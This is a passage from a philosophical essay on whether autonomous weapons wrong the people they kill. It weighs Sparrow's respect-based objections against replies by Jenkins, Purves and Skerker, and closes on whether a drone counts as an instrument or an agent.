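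Even a sincere accusation can be mistaken. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie ran a game and wrongly told people that they had failed to win. Afterwards, 65% of them held it at least partly accountable, while none said the same of a vending machine. But experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, and 71% of the participants thought that it was acting by itself, so the blame was aimed at a machine that was not making its own decisions. Similarly, people in medieval Europe executed pigs for murder and condemned a rooster for laying an egg. Strawson's account concerns when resentment is appropriate, which cannot be established by surveying when people feel it.

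### What enemies owe one another

If a weapon never broke the laws of war, there would be much less to blame anyone for. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might one day identify ships, tanks and aircraft more reliably than people can, at least in restricted areas. He then looks for an objection that would apply even then.

Sparrow draws on "War and Massacre", a 1972 essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel thought that even violence has to be a response to the person who suffers it. If a man is throwing grenades at you, you may fire at him, but not at his wife and children to distract him, even if that would work equally well. Firing at him is a response to him and what he is doing, while firing at his family uses them as a tool. Sparrow takes Nagel to mean that fighters must relate to each other as persons even while they try to kill each other.

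When an autonomous weapon chooses a target, that relation seems to be missing. The drone isn't a person, and no person has considered the man at the mortar and decided that he should die. Sparrow thinks this is profoundly disrespectful, even if the man is a lawful target. Türk may have meant something similar when he said that machines can't understand the value of a life.

But Sparrow recognizes that this argument works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is merely a tool, the commander is the killer, and the relation holds between her and the man she kills. She doesn't know who he is, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When someone lays a mine, it isn't yet settled who will step on it. If those people can stand in the right relation to the people they kill, so can she. Sparrow adds that the comparison may make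 people more uneasy about missiles and mines rather than less uneasy about robots. He also notes that manufacturers who praise a weapon for making complex decisions alone can't easily call it a mere tool.

Sparrow therefore has a version of the argument that works even if the weapon is a tool. What counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. A survey found strong public hostility to robots that kill. Sparrow concludes that people already regard sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin, and that this is enough to justify trying to ban the weapons.

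Convention gives weaker support than the original argument did. Some people who oppose killer robots in a survey may only expect them to malfunction. An objection based on convention would also fade if the next generation grew up with the weapons and saw nothing wrong with them, while the complaint that nobody decided would still be just as strong.

Jenkins and Purves use Nagel's essay to argue against Sparrow. Nagel objected to attacking an enemy through the lives of civilians, so they argue that if autonomous weapons became much better than soldiers at sparing civilians, using them could be more respectful. Sparrow replies that respect for the people a weapon spares doesn't settle whether using it respects those it kills, and that some weapons are evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues are unconvinced, pointing out that poison gas and napalm are considered evil because they are cruel,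 and that an autonomous weapon need not be any crueller than a rifle.

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), answers the point about cruelty. He argues that accepted weapons cause so much suffering that it is hard to single out the forbidden ones by how much they hurt. He also thinks some of the forbidden weapons can spare civilians, since an army can lay mines inside a marked and fenced field. These are fair points against other explanations of why some weapons are evil, but they don't prove that disrespect is the right explanation. Jenkins and Purves have the better argument about the boy, who would surely rather live than have a human being decide about him. They have said less about the man at the mortar, who dies whether a human or a machine decides.

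### A permission that machines cannot hold

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins nevertheless think that Sparrow was partly right, and they try to explain how. They start from the traditional view that enemy soldiers may try to kill each other without wronging each other. On their account, each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by the other side and gains permission to attack them in return. People implicitly accept these terms when they take on the role of a soldier, much as residents of a decent state implicitly accept that the police may arrest them on reasonable suspicion.

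A soldier gives this permission only to beings who can have duties. Such a being must be able to treat moral rules as moral rules and to understand what a life is worth to the person living it. Skerker and his co-authors think people understand this because they have plans of their own and know that they will die. They can't conceive of a machine that fears death or savours life.

They argue that the officer can't pass on her permission to kill. A client who shows her accountant her private papers hasn't allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive can't let his seven-year-old daughter take over a negotiation. An officer who sends a drone to do the killing therefore wrongs the soldiers it kills, even if they were all lawful targets. A wounded soldier has no grounds to resent an enemy who shot him according to the rules, but he can rationally resent an officer who sent a machine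 after him.

The account has some awkward results. It implies that an army would also wrong its enemies by sending dogs, children or sadists to fight them, which Skerker and colleagues accept. But they also say that a being with duties has the capacity to suffer over the decision to take a life. A soldier who feels no guilt may lack that capacity. If so, he would wrong every enemy he killed, however scrupulously he followed the rules, although no court has ever treated a lawful killing as a crime because the soldier felt no guilt.

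The example of the accountant is also less helpful than it seems. He isn't allowed to send the papers to another firm, but he can put the figures into a spreadsheet, because permission to do a job usually includes permission to use tools. The argument therefore works only if the drone is more than a tool. And since the contract is imaginary, its terms are open to dispute. Soldiers choosing the terms in advance might well prefer facing a drone that reliably accepts surrender to facing a frightened nineteen-year-old. If the drone can't have duties, they couldn't give it permission, but perhaps they could give permission to the officer, on condition that she used only drones of that kind.

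Skerker and his co-authors consider only volunteers, and they don't say whether the objection outweighs the lives that the weapons might save. They say in a note that one of the three doesn't share the feeling that it is worse to be killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

### An instrument or an agent

All of these arguments face a dilemma. If the weapon is only an instrument, then its users do the killing, and calling the weapon moral only describes them. If it is an agent, it owes its victims recognition and an account of what it did, and it may be unable to give either.

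Skerker and his co-authors consider a version of this dilemma. They grant that a simple weapon is a tool, so their objection doesn't apply to a landmine and probably doesn't apply to the drone with fixed rules or to most autonomous weapons now in service. A weapon good enough to obey the laws of war is a harder case, because it might seem to need an understanding of the value of life. If it had that understanding, soldiers could give it permission after all.

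They answer by distinguishing three kinds of mistake. A soldier can take a camera for a gun, react a moment too late, or weigh lives wrongly even when he knows all the facts. Only the last is a failure of moral judgement. A machine might break the rules less often than soldiers do because it sees better and reacts faster, even if it has no moral judgement.

That is plausible, but one would expect the same of a very good instrument. Skerker and his co-authors' argument requires a weapon that is enough of an agent to come between the officer and the man it kills, but not enough of one to have duties. Child soldiers show that such agents can exist. Whether the learning drone is one may depend on how well the officer knows what it will treat as a reason to fire.

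Suppose the drone is an instrument. People can meet their obligations through instruments that work while they sleep. A tenant who sets up a standing order pays his rent, even though a bank's computer moves the money, and his landlord can't complain that their relation has broken down. If a commander has made sure her drone will hold its fire whenever someone surrenders, she has likewise spared the man with raised hands, though she will never know he existed. She has also decided that anyone who shells the village may be killed. The drone's behavior therefore matters morally, because it determines whether she keeps her commitments. But this covers only the situations she foresaw. If she never considered that a boy might carry water to a mortar crew, she made no decision about him beyond trusting the drone.

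If the drone is an agent, it could give its victims much of what it owes them. It could treat surrender as a claim on it, stop attacking anyone who surrendered, give its real reasons afterwards and accept correction. It might still be incapable of remorse and have nothing to lose. If that makes it unfit to kill people, the officer who sent it has wronged its victims, just as a militia leader wrongs people by sending children to kill them.

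This is a problem for anyone using both of Sparrow's arguments. If sending the weapon is disrespectful, then whoever sent it is responsible for the disrespect, and the 2007 argument by elimination did not rule out everyone who could be responsible. The person who launched the drone would have to answer to the boy's mother for that decision. But she might be unable to explain why the drone mistook the boy's can of water for ammunition, and the mother would have to get that explanation from the drone.
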